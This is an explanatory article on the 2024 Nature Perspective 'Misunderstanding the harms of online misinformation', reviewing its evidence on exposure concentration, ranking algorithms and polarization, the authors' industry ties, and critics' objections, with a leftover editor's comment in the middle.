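# "Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation": the 2024 Nature paper by Ceren Budak and coauthors, its evidence and its critics

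## What does the paper claim, and what was it answering?

*Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* is an article about false and extremist content on social media, published in Nature in June 2024. Its authors, Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan, David Rothschild, Emily Thorson and Duncan Watts, argue that journalists and public intellectuals often make sweeping claims about false content online that much of the research does not support. They read that research as showing that most people see little of such content and that a small, motivated minority sees most of it.

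Nature classes the article as a Perspective, a type of article that argues a position from existing research. In the podcast *Demystifying the Disinformation Marketplace*, from Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, Budak described it as a summary of past scholarship. The article has no new data to reanalyse, so critics have to challenge the choice of studies or the weight the authors put on them.

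Some of those studies are the authors' own. Watts leads the Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, which studies Americans' news consumption, and has worked with Homa Hosseinmardi on what leads people to extreme YouTube videos. Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research, worked with Watts on a study that found publicly shared Facebook links were more likely to be false news than links people did not share publicly. Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, studies the audiences of untrustworthy websites and false beliefs about politics and health.

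Thorson, who studies press coverage of misinformation at Syracuse University, argues in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* that journalists find misinformation especially serious partly because it can undermine their own work. Budak trained as a computer scientist and now studies public discourse on digital platforms at the University of Michigan, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Ceren Budak* (2026). One of Budak's projects traced the advertising money behind low-credibility news sites.

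### The terms

Misinformation here means false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is the narrower term for content that someone spreads in order to deceive or harm. Most of the difficulty in defining misinformation comes from the word "misleading". In Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden pointed out that anyone can make the problem look smaller by counting only absurdities such as flat-Earth theories. It looks much larger if the count includes partly true content that someone has taken out of context or used to make a bad argument.

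Budak concedes much of this. Fact-checkers disagree about which publishers belong on a list of unreliable ones. In an earlier study, Budak's team found that misinformation made up between 3 and 40 percent of Twitter conversation about the 2016 election, depending on the list they used. The claim that most people see little misinformation therefore depends on how misinformation is counted, and the claim is weaker for misleading content than for fabrication.

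Exposure means content appeared in front of a person, whether or not they reacted. Engagement covers liking, sharing and commenting. Gardiner, in *Examining Media Coverage of Misinformation*, an explainer from Watts and Rothschild's project on media bias, notes that engagement data are easier for researchers to get, so people tend to judge how common misinformation is by its likes and shares. But what people share in public differs from what they read in private. Someone may also share a false story to show loyalty to a group, as Budak observed, even if the story didn't change their mind.

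A ranking algorithm, such as the one behind Facebook's News Feed, launched in 2006, is software that chooses and orders what a user sees. The authors contrast the influence of these algorithms with audience demand, which is people's own wish for a kind of content. People show that demand by searching for the content, subscribing to it or following links to it. The two influences are hard to separate in practice because a click on a recommended video reflects both.

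### The three disputed claims

The first claim the paper disputes is that average exposure to false and extremist content is high. Reissman (2024), in *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Misinformation Online*, the University of Pennsylvania's account of the paper, gives an example of a statistic used to support this claim. In 2017 Facebook reported that posts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. The authors do not dispute the number, but they object that it is usually reported without the total amount of content people saw. Those posts were about 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their News Feeds.

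The second is that algorithms are the main cause of the exposure. As an example, Budak and coauthors quote The New York Times, which stated that "it is well known that social media amplifies misinformation and other harmful content". They reply that people who see a lot of such content have mostly gone looking for it.

Rothschild discounts the role of algorithms more strongly than Budak does. He told Reissman that "it's personal preferences, not algorithms that lead people to this content". Budak told CASBS that demand explains more than algorithms do, but that this does not mean algorithms have no influence. Budak's version is easier to defend because it allows that algorithms could increase people's existing demand for such content, which Rothschild's sentence, taken literally, rules out.

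The third claim is that social media is a primary cause of wider problems, including polarization and political violence. In Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), Rothschild gave the example of the yellow vest protests in France. He agreed that protesters organised them on Facebook, but said that France has had riots for a couple of hundred years and that rioters found ways to organise before Facebook existed. He distinguished the proximate cause (the channel people happened to use) from the underlying one (whatever made them want to riot).

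France's long history of riots shows that Facebook is not necessary for a riot, but it doesn't show whether Facebook made these protests larger or faster than they would otherwise have been. A careful critic would argue that Facebook did. Rothschild acknowledged a similar uncertainty about the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, calling it a "tricky" question whether such things could have happened in an offline world.

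Rothschild attributes the errors in the public story mostly to incentives. Negative stories are popular and nuance is hard. Blaming algorithms also suggests a manageable remedy, fixing them, and lets people avoid the less comfortable thought that some of the public wants racist or degrading material and used to find it in books, films and radio. The authors felt that their research was not "breaking through", and they chose a Perspective in Nature to reach people outside universities, because public discussion affects where research money goes and which problems platforms come under pressure to solve.

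### What the paper leaves out

The paper's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It concerns how false and extremist content on social media affects mass opinion, and its evidence comes mostly from the USA and Western Europe. The authors set aside mental health and social trust, so a finding that Instagram makes teenagers unhappy, for example, would not count against their argument.

The researchers also don't claim that social media is harmless. Rothschild told Reissman that "social media use can be harmful" and needs further study. Budak goes further and considers the usual story too easy on the companies. Platforms look good if the public judges them by what the average user sees, because that user sees very little misinformation. The numbers are much worse for the users who consume the most. Budak wants platforms to answer for those users, and the paper's recommendations take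 up that demand.

Budak also said that the paper is "just as much about not over claiming" as about anything else. In the same interview, Budak doubted that any single research design could capture how a person is influenced both online and offline. Budak also complained that many researchers study social media partly because its data are easy to collect, while most Americans still get most of their news from television. Budak's interest had shifted from whether messages are true towards whether they persuade and do harm, because people may agree about a message's effect even when they disagree about its truth.

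The argument is also limited in time, because much of it rests on platforms built around news feeds. Rothschild told Undark that the short videos of TikTok, Reels and YouTube Shorts are a very different experience from the news feeds of a few years earlier, and that researchers would have to keep monitoring the change.

### Review and industry ties

The authors submitted the paper on October 13, 2021, and Nature accepted it on April 11, 2024. According to Rothschild, they began with a few theories about the gap between academic work and public discussion, reviewed the literature, and ended with 154 citations. During review they went through the text "line by line" to check that the literature supported each statement, and they added new research as it came out, including some that conflicted with their original idea. Starting from a thesis and then gathering the literature is normal for a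 Perspective, but in a systematic review, researchers set the rules for including studies before they know what the studies found.

The named reviewers included David Rand, who studies why people believe and share false news, and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, who was evidently not persuaded. Lewandowsky coauthored an opposing comment that Nature published on the same day as the paper. He also coauthored *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024), with Ecker, Tay and colleagues, which disputes the argument that misinformation is of little concern because it is rare. Having a sceptical reviewer gives some assurance that the authors faced the obvious objections, but it doesn't show that the field agrees with them.

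The authors disclosed ties to Microsoft, Meta, Google and Yahoo, which is better than common practice in the field. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They found that 49 percent had funding, collaboration or employment ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that were recent enough for the journal's rules to call for disclosure. Only 20 percent gave any sign of a link to industry in the published text.

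Disclosure does not remove the worry, though, because the worry is mostly about which research companies support, not about dishonesty. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues describe how a company can shape a field without altering any results. It funds sincere researchers whose interests already suit it, which helps their careers. It can also favour research that traces a product's harms to its users rather than its design, as when fossil fuel companies sponsored work on personal carbon footprints. The argument that audience demand matters more than algorithms, whatever its merits, also shifts attention from a product's design to its users.

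The 2026 study lends this some support. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted their articles by topic and found that industry ties were unusually common in work on misinformation sharing and sparse in work on platform dynamics. They acknowledge that they cannot definitively show that the funding redirected anyone's attention. Researchers who study user behaviour may need the companies' data more often. A pattern across 295 articles also cannot establish whether this particular paper is wrong.

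Undark asked Rothschild how a Microsoft employee would reassure readers that the study was not an effort to play down the harm of profitable products. Rothschild pointed to the four academic coauthors and the "incredibly rigorous" review. Rothschild said that Microsoft Research follows the model of Bell Labs, the telephone company laboratory known for its scientific freedom, and does not vet its researchers' publications. Rothschild also thought the subject was "pretty far afoot" from the company's business.

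This answers the charge of censorship well but the charge of selection only partly, because a company that never vets a paper still chooses whom to hire and fund. Academic coauthors are less of a safeguard than they sound, since university researchers often have ties to companies, and the disclosures list three companies besides Rothschild's employer. The last point is the weakest because Microsoft owns LinkedIn, although LinkedIn isn't the platform that critics of online misinformation usually have in mind.

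Budak's record is probably better evidence of independence than anything in Rothschild's reply. For the advertising project, Budak's team used software that visited news sites every day and recorded where their ads came from, so no platform had to grant access or could ask for a say over the results. The team found that ten mainstream ad servers carried 60 percent of the ad traffic on low-credibility news sites, and that Google alone accounted for roughly half. Budak took the findings to people at Google, one of whom replied that the company did not want to be an arbiter of truth and that advertisers could already block any site they liked. Budak asked whether advertisers used that option and was told that they mostly did not.

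<!-- Note to the editor: S6 (the full text on researchdmr.com) is not used here, because the note on it leaves the decision to you after the nature.com refusal. The quotation from The Atlantic and the author-by-author disclosures are only in S6, so both are missing. The reviewers' names, the list of companies and the statement of scope come from your brief. -->

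## How much false content do people see, and who sees it?

Budak and colleagues attribute the belief that false content is everywhere to four mistakes in how commentators use numbers. Commentators cite the number of views false content received without giving the platform's total views. They leave out everything else a person reads and watches. They treat average exposure as typical when a few heavy users have raised the average, and they treat likes and shares as a measure of what people saw.

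A large view count can be a tiny share of all views on a platform. The New York Times reported that a deceptively edited clip of Joe Biden from the 2020 election had more than 17 million views on social media. Facebook's 20 most viewed US posts in the first quarter of 2023 had a combined 776.3 million views, which was only 0.04 percent of US views on the platform. That implies a total of about 1.9 trillion views, of which 17 million would be about 9 in every million. The comparison is rough because the clip's views came from several platforms and a different year.

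But a denominator this large makes any post's share look small. The 20 most popular posts on Facebook together came to only 0.04 percent, so by this standard no single post matters, true or false. The calculation does show that 17 million views doesn't mean the whole country was watching, but it is little help in judging how the clip affected the people who watched it.

It is more useful to measure false content as a share of all the information a person sees. Budak and colleagues argue that a message usually needs repetition to have even a brief effect, and that competing messages weaken it. In a 2018 Gallup survey, Americans estimated that 65 percent of the news they saw on social media was misinformation. But in most of the studies that Budak and colleagues cite, untrustworthy sources account for less than 10 percent of news or political links.

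Averages are misleading here because exposure to false posts is so uneven. Suppose 1,000 users see 10,000 false posts in total, and 1 percent of the users see 80 percent of the posts. The mean of 10 posts per user is correct but describes almost nobody. The ten heaviest users see an average of 800 each, and the other 990 see an average of about 2.

Budak and colleagues take their engagement figures from the study of shared Facebook links that Rothschild and Watts worked on. Among links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0 percent of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5 percent in representative data. Anyone working only from widely shared links would therefore overestimate fake news sites' share of clicks by nearly three times. Both figures count clicks, so the gap reflects which links people choose to share publicly and is not a direct comparison of shares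 with views.

### The main studies

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched voter registration records to 16,442 Twitter accounts and tracked them from August to early December 2016. They couldn't see what people looked at, so they sampled tweets from the accounts each person followed, kept the political ones that linked to outside websites, and checked the links against a list of fake news sites.

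Those sites supplied 5.0 percent of the potential exposures, and 1 percent of the accounts received 80 percent of the potential exposures to fake news. Excluding the heaviest accounts, fake news sites made up 1.18 percent of the political links in the average person's feed. If people see about 5 percent of what their feeds contain, the average person saw about ten fake news links in the last month of the campaign.

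Budak and colleagues give a different figure from this study. They write that untrustworthy sources made up 6.7 percent of the political links "seen" on Twitter, but 6.7 percent is the share of links that people in the panel posted themselves. The authors have confused engagement with exposure, a mistake they warn against. The exposure figures are lower and would have supported their case better.

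The 80 percent figure may also understate ordinary users' share of the content that people actually saw. The median account in the heaviest group had almost 4,700 political links a day in its feed, against 49 for the median panel member. Nobody reads 4,700 links a day, and Grinberg and colleagues thought many of the most active accounts were probably partly automated. Substantial exposure was also more common on the right, where 16.3 percent of people got at least a twentieth of their political links from fake news sites, compared with 2.5 percent on the left.

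Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020) used web browsing records instead. Budak and colleagues report that 490 untrustworthy sites received 5.9 percent of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. The fifth of Americans with the most conservative information diets made 62 percent of those visits. The 62 percent figure isn't comparable with the 1 percent on Twitter because it describes a group defined by politics, not by how often its members visited the sites.

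The Perspective is inconsistent about how this study identified its sites. In one passage, Budak and coauthors say that the study used the list of 490. In another, they say that it relied on NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and they credit the list of 490 to a study by Altay, Nielsen and Fletcher. That second study found that untrustworthy sites had between 0.1 and 4.4 percent of web traffic in four Western countries. Budak and coauthors appear to have swapped the two references. This doesn't affect the percentages, but it will confuse readers looking for what either study counted.

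In *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) measured fake news as a share of a broader total, nearly everything Americans watch and read on a screen. Rothschild and Watts were among the coauthors. They combined Nielsen's television panel of about 100,000 people with panels that tracked desktop and mobile use from 2016 to 2018. Americans spent about 460 minutes a day on media, and 86 percent of that had nothing to do with news. Fake news sites took up 0.15 percent of the total, or roughly 40 seconds a day. Budak and colleagues give the share as 0.1 percent.

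The same 40 seconds are a much larger share when compared only with time spent on news. They equal about 1 percent of the time Americans spent on news of all kinds, and about 7 percent of the 9.7 minutes a day they spent on online news. The second figure is close to the 5.9 percent from browsing records. Correct percentages from the same dataset can therefore differ by a factor of nearly fifty, depending on the total used.

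Allen and colleagues counted no TV station as fake because they judged that none exists mainly to broadcast falsehoods, so including television could only lower the share of fake news in the total. They said their study did not cover misleading material in ordinary news programmes.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) studied exposure to extremist channels on YouTube, which is different from exposure to false content. According to Budak and colleagues, fewer than 10 percent of viewers saw any video from such a channel in autumn 2020, and 6.3 percent of users accounted for 79.8 percent of the exposure. In another study they cite, consumption of vaccine-sceptical content was even more concentrated, with less than 1 percent of Americans consuming 85 percent of it between 2016 and 2019.

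### The Russian accounts

Facebook's figure of 126 million Americans reached by Russian posts doesn't measure how many posts each of them saw. The evidence for Twitter is better. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked the survey answers of 1,496 American users to the posts in their feeds between April and November 2016.

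They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts. But 1 percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, mean exposure was about four Russian posts a day, and the median was zero. Respondents averaged 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians that month.

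Some of this unevenness is normal on Twitter, where a few people follow far more accounts than everyone else. The top 1 percent also received 24 percent of exposures to posts from domestic news media and 37 percent of exposures to posts from politicians. Exposure to the Russian accounts was far more concentrated, and strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many of their posts as Democrats or independents were. Most of this exposure came through retweets by ordinary accounts that people followed, so people could be heavily exposed to Russian propaganda without looking for it.

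Eady and colleagues also surveyed the same people before the campaign and again just before the election. They asked about eight policy issues, how far apart the candidates seemed, and which candidate people preferred. They later obtained a record of how the respondents voted. Changes in people's answers did not differ meaningfully with their exposure to the Russian accounts. The estimated change in support for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

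This is good evidence against a large swing among Twitter users, but weaker evidence against a very small one, because the top of the interval roughly equals Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so any effect on the whole electorate would have been smaller. Exposure to the Russian posts was not randomly assigned, and Eady and colleagues caution against reading the relationships as causal. They did not examine other platforms or the hacking of emails, and they acknowledge that the public reaction to the campaign may itself have done harm.

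### Counting sites instead of stories

Most of these figures rest on source-level measures, in which researchers list untrustworthy sites and count everything from them without checking each item. This can overcount false content, because much of what an untrustworthy site publishes is true. It can also undercount it, because the list will miss some bad sites and a false story in a reputable newspaper counts as reliable. The Twitter count left out memes, screenshots and claims that people typed out themselves, because these have no outside link. Most of the studies also lack data on what people see inside mobile apps.

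Budak and colleagues acknowledge both overcounting and undercounting, and reply that different methods produce broadly similar results. This is somewhat reassuring, but methods that share a flaw will also agree. There is no reason to expect the overcount and the undercount to cancel out.

Estimates also depend on which sites are counted. Grinberg and colleagues found that sites publishing almost nothing but fabricated stories supplied 0.7 percent of political exposures. Adding sites such as Infowars, whose falsehoods reflected a flawed editorial process, and more doubtful cases raises the figure sevenfold, to 5.0 percent. Neither figure includes misleading stories in mainstream newspapers.

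### Does the low figure depend on the definition?

Critics mainly object that these figures rest on a narrow definition of misinformation. Ecker, van der Linden and colleagues argue that misinformation is common enough to matter under any reasonably inclusive definition. In *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024), Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw make this objection to the Perspective directly, writing that Budak and coauthors found minimal exposure "by measuring so-called 'click-bait'", meaning false claims from unreliable clickbait news sites. They argue that the effects would be much larger under a definition that included hyperpartisan content from mainstream and alternative outlets.

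Pasquetto and colleagues describe the paper inaccurately, because the studies that Budak and coauthors reviewed cover more than clickbait. Allen and colleagues included hyperpartisan sites such as Breitbart in their 0.15 percent figure. Other studies counted extremist YouTube channels, Russian influence accounts and vaccine-sceptical pages. So the figures already included some of the content covered by the wider definition that Pasquetto and colleagues ask for.

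They are right about mainstream outlets, though, which the source lists treat as trustworthy by design. An essay in Scientific American makes the same complaint and extends it to politicians, arguing that debunking every fake news link on Facebook would not have stopped Donald Trump from making false statements in televised debates before tens of millions of people. Rothschild, a coauthor of the Perspective, had made a similar point when the study of Americans' media diets came out in 2020. He told Inverse that people worried about misinformation should look at "untruthfulness that occurs in the mainstream, where people are consuming."

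Duncan Watts, a coauthor of the Nature paper, also worked on *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024), which studied 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that circulated in the first three months of 2021. The study compared links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged links that still cast doubt on the vaccines. It defined impact as exposure combined with persuasive effect, so a story has no impact if nobody sees it or if it changes nobody's mind.

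The researchers estimated persuasion by showing people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measuring how their intention to get vaccinated changed. Other participants rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political slant. Headlines suggesting that the vaccine was harmful, whether true or false, lowered people's intention to get vaccinated. The team used these results to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 links, weighted each prediction by the link's views, and calculated the total effect per user across Facebook's roughly 233 million American users.

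A rough calculation for flagged links gives nearly the same answer as the full model. According to CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, flagged links had 8.7 million views, or about 0.037 per user. In the experiments, false claims about the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying the views per user by that effect gives a fall of about 0.056 percentage points per user, compared with the published estimate of 0.05.

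Unflagged vaccine-sceptical links were less persuasive per view than flagged ones, but Facebook users saw them hundreds of millions of times. They lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points, 46 times the estimated effect of the flagged links. One Chicago Tribune story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine, reached more than 50 million users and had over six times as many views as all the flagged links together.

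The 2.28-point figure is a rough estimate. It relies on a survey in which people reported their intentions right after reading a headline, and it assumes that headlines have the same effect in a Facebook feed and that the effects of many stories add up. The ratio of 46 is more reliable, because those assumptions apply to flagged and unflagged links alike. It doesn't compare false stories with true ones, though, because fact-checkers review only a fraction of what circulates and some of the unflagged links may also have been false.

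The study supports the Perspective on outright falsehood, since flagged links received only 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links and their total effect was small. But low exposure to untrustworthy sites is not very reassuring, because most of the harm the study estimated came from content that a source-level measure would usually miss.

Whether that content is misinformation is harder to settle. The story was accurate in reporting that the doctor had died and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating. The problem was what readers would infer about the vaccine from a single death. A definition broad enough to include the story would count much more content as misinformation, including accurate reporting that no fact-checker could call false. The critics have not shown that a broader definition would be as easy to apply consistently as a narrow one.

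### Newer measurements from Europe

More recent work avoids the source-level problem by checking individual posts. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025. The fact-checking organisation and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts by searching for keywords on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They drew 500 posts per platform in each country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views, and professional fact-checkers judged each one.

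The results are much higher than 0.15 percent. Misinformation made up 25 percent of the sample on TikTok, 15 percent on Facebook, 12 percent on YouTube, 11 percent on X, 8 percent on Instagram and 1 percent on LinkedIn. In the earlier round, reported in Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), the figures were about 20 percent for TikTok and about 8.5 percent for YouTube.

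Much of the gap comes from the denominator. These are shares of posts on five contentious topics, with entertainment, sport and other irrelevant posts removed, so they don't mean that a quarter of what people watch on TikTok is false. The calculation compares misinformation with credible posts and unverifiable ones, such as opinions. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "migrants", and half were phrases that often or mostly appear in misleading claims, such as "climate scam". Including those phrases probably raised the percentages, although weighting by views limits the effect of obscure posts.

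Science Feedback did not measure what share of people's viewing the five topics made up. Allen and colleagues found that news, including headlines people only scrolled past, made up 4.2 percent of the time Americans spent online. If the five topics took up a similar share of TikTok viewing, misinformation on them would be about 1 percent of what people watched there. This estimate applies an American figure from before TikTok's rise to Europe, so it shows only that the two sets of results need not conflict.

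The European work did find a kind of misinformation that the older studies would have missed. Health accounted for 43 percent of the false or misleading posts, and the most common theme was that diet or natural remedies can treat major diseases. A video claiming that lemon detoxifies the body does not come from a fake news site, and its maker may never post about politics, so researchers studying the 2016 election had no reason to look for it.

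Science Feedback also reports that 24 percent of the misinformation on TikTok used AI-generated images or video, as did 19 percent on YouTube and 7 percent on Facebook. Given the overall misinformation rates, that means AI-made misinformation was about 6 percent of TikTok posts on these topics and a little over 2 percent of YouTube posts. The fact-checkers did not try to identify AI-written text, so the true shares may be higher. Only 16.5 percent of the AI-made misinformation carried a visible label.

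Science Feedback sampled posts, not people, so its results can't show whether a small minority saw most of this content. The concentration figures that Budak and colleagues rely on come mainly from Twitter, YouTube and web browsing between 2016 and 2020. TikTok users mostly watch videos the platform picks for them rather than posts from accounts they follow, so exposure there could be more evenly spread.

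## Do algorithms and false content cause the harms blamed on them?

Platforms choose much of what people watch. Budak and colleagues consider whether this exposes people to more false content than they would have found for themselves, and whether the content changes anyone. They answer the first question mostly with evidence about audience demand. On the second, they argue that people who blame social media for polarization or violence have rarely shown that it is the cause.

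### Turning the algorithm off

The most comprehensive test of a ranking algorithm known to Budak and colleagues took place during the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. After three months, the change had no measurable effect on a range of political attitudes.

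Budak and colleagues take this as a sign that algorithms mostly show people posts from accounts they chose to follow, or on subjects they have shown interest in. Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had changed its ranking during the study period. As *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) summarises the objection, a temporary measure may explain why the ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content. If so, the experiment compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that had less of this content than usual. The finding on attitudes would also be weaker evidence of the algorithm's effects in ordinary times.

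The same paper cites Bandy and Diakopoulos's analysis of browsing data from the 2020 election. They found that Facebook as a whole amplified low-quality publishers, but that changes to its ranking reduced visits to them. A company can evidently increase or reduce this kind of exposure, so a result for one version of an algorithm is weak evidence about algorithms in general.

### What YouTube viewers look for

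Much of the evidence for audience demand comes from YouTube. In the browsing data that Hosseinmardi and colleagues published in 2021, 41 percent of views of far-right videos came from links outside YouTube, and 36 percent came directly after another YouTube video. The algorithm could still have contributed, because many of the views in that 36 percent could have followed a recommendation, and the other 23 percent could include videos that YouTube suggested on its homepage.

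Chen, Nyhan and colleagues found that many viewers of extremist channels subscribed to them or arrived through links from fringe sites such as 4chan. These viewers were more likely to have already expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment, so the videos they watched later can't have created those attitudes. Only 0.4 percent of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist channels, but that is an average over all recommendations, and the share could be much higher for people who already watch such channels.

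Viewing records can't show what a person would have watched by simply accepting YouTube's recommendations. To find out, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used bots, programs that watch videos automatically. Each bot first played videos from a real person's viewing history, so that YouTube would give it recommendations similar to that person's. It then followed those recommendations instead of the person's own choices. The bots saw less partisan content than the people did. If recommendations had been leading these people to partisan videos, the bots should have seen more.

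The design can't show how a person came to want partisan videos, because the viewing history that trains the bot may already include videos YouTube recommended, and those may have shaped the person's taste. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback limits what such studies can show.

The shutdown of Parler, a far-right social network that went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, is another test of demand. Budak and colleagues cite a study that found no discernible change in overall consumption of fringe content, because people moved to similar sites. But Parler's users had already chosen a site for its politics. Banning accounts from a mainstream platform may work differently, since people who come across false posts by chance have little reason to follow the banned accounts elsewhere. The extremism researcher J.M. Berger (2024) describes a study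 in which such bans reduced misinformation on the platform that imposed them.

### Turning the algorithm on

Another weakness of the Meta experiment was that its participants had used the ranked feed before the study began. If the algorithm had already changed their opinions or the accounts they followed, switching it off might not have undone those changes.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this without X's cooperation in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could test a switch in either direction. They randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76 percent had been using the ranked feed before the experiment.

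Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed moved to the right on several current issues. About 25 percent of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on these opinions, although that comparison included three times as many people.

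Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and would keep seeing those activists' posts if they later switched back to the chronological feed. The ranked feed showed more posts from political activists and more conservative content than the chronological one. News organisations supplied 11 percent of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 27 percent in the chronological feed.

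Other research makes this explanation plausible. In *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders* (2024), Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak tracked about 900,000 followers of some 5,000 Twitter users who had shared false health stories. Only 0.52 percent of these connections ended each month, or about 6 percent over a year. Who people follow can also affect what they think. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers gave young American adults incentives to follow progressive-minded video creators, and the participants' policy attitudes moved to the left.

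The asymmetry may instead arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently from people who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured differences and got similar results, but acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality.

The experiment weakens the paper's case on algorithms. An algorithm may have lasting effects that switching it off doesn't reveal, so the Meta result can no longer support the inference that algorithms mostly reflect users' preferences. This most weakens Rothschild's version of the claim, which gives algorithms no role.

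The more careful claim, that there is limited evidence of large effects on public attitudes, holds up better. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects were small by the usual conventions, though they appeared after only seven weeks (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*). The study also covered only one platform and measured conservative content rather than false content.

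### Polarization and the missing comparison

People who use social media more tend to dislike the other party more, and both social media use and polarization have grown over the past few decades. Neither pattern shows whether social media use causes polarization or the reverse. Studies cited by Budak and colleagues, which tracked the same people over time, suggest that hostility toward the other party leads people to use social media more.

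Determining what social media caused would require comparing the world as it is with the same world without social media, which nobody can observe. Deactivation studies approximate this comparison for individuals by paying randomly chosen people to leave a platform for a time. In the USA, leaving Facebook in 2018 had no measurable effect on affective polarization but reduced polarization on political issues. In a study during the 2020 election, leaving Facebook reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

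In Bosnia and Herzegovina, leaving Facebook made people's views of outgroup members less positive. People who leave still talk to neighbours and watch television, which may be more divisive than Facebook.

A study that finds "no measurable effect" may also have missed a real one. An experiment by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) shows how easily this could happen. They reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which Science published in 2025 under a different title. Before the 2024 US election, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that contained at least four of them. After three days of normal use, the extension pushed flagged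 posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

After a week, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95 percent interval 0.15 to 4.06), while those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that these effects equal about three years of the long-term change in American partisan hostility. But the interval for the warming effect only just excludes zero. With half as many participants, it would probably have included zero, and the same effect would have counted as "no measurable effect".

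Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on affective polarization, but their estimate was precise enough to make a sizeable effect of the feed setting unlikely. The two X experiments are compatible, because a chronological feed still contains hostile posts from accounts a person follows, whereas Piccardi's extension targeted those posts directly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with 9,386 users, tested five other ranking systems and also reports that ranking can reduce polarization.

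These experiments make it harder to argue that content on social media has no effect on affective polarization. They are weaker evidence that misinformation is to blame, because Piccardi's model flagged posts for hostility, not falsehood. All the participants also had at least some politics in their feeds. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

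None of these studies can measure what social media does to a whole society. When one person leaves Facebook or gets a different feed, that person's friends, politicians and newspapers carry on as before. If everyone's feed changed, politicians might campaign differently and editors might choose different stories. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) analyses a whole online debate and finds that a chronological feed would make it less segregated, even though Gauthier and colleagues found no change in individuals' polarization. Because this result comes from modelling rather than an experiment on a whole platform, it is better evidence that such an effect is possible than of how large it would be.

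Budak and colleagues accept much of this. They think the question of social media's total effect on society is "probably unanswerable", as it is for television, and they grant that social media may push news producers towards sensational coverage. They also describe the evidence linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest as worrying. Small average effects on opinion are not very reassuring there, because a few people are enough to commit violence.

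### Symptom or cause?

The debate over misinformation itself has shifted from how much of it people see to whether it has any effect. Ecker and colleagues reject the view that misinformation has no causal influence on notable political or behavioural outcomes. They argue that research shows it affects both beliefs and behaviour.

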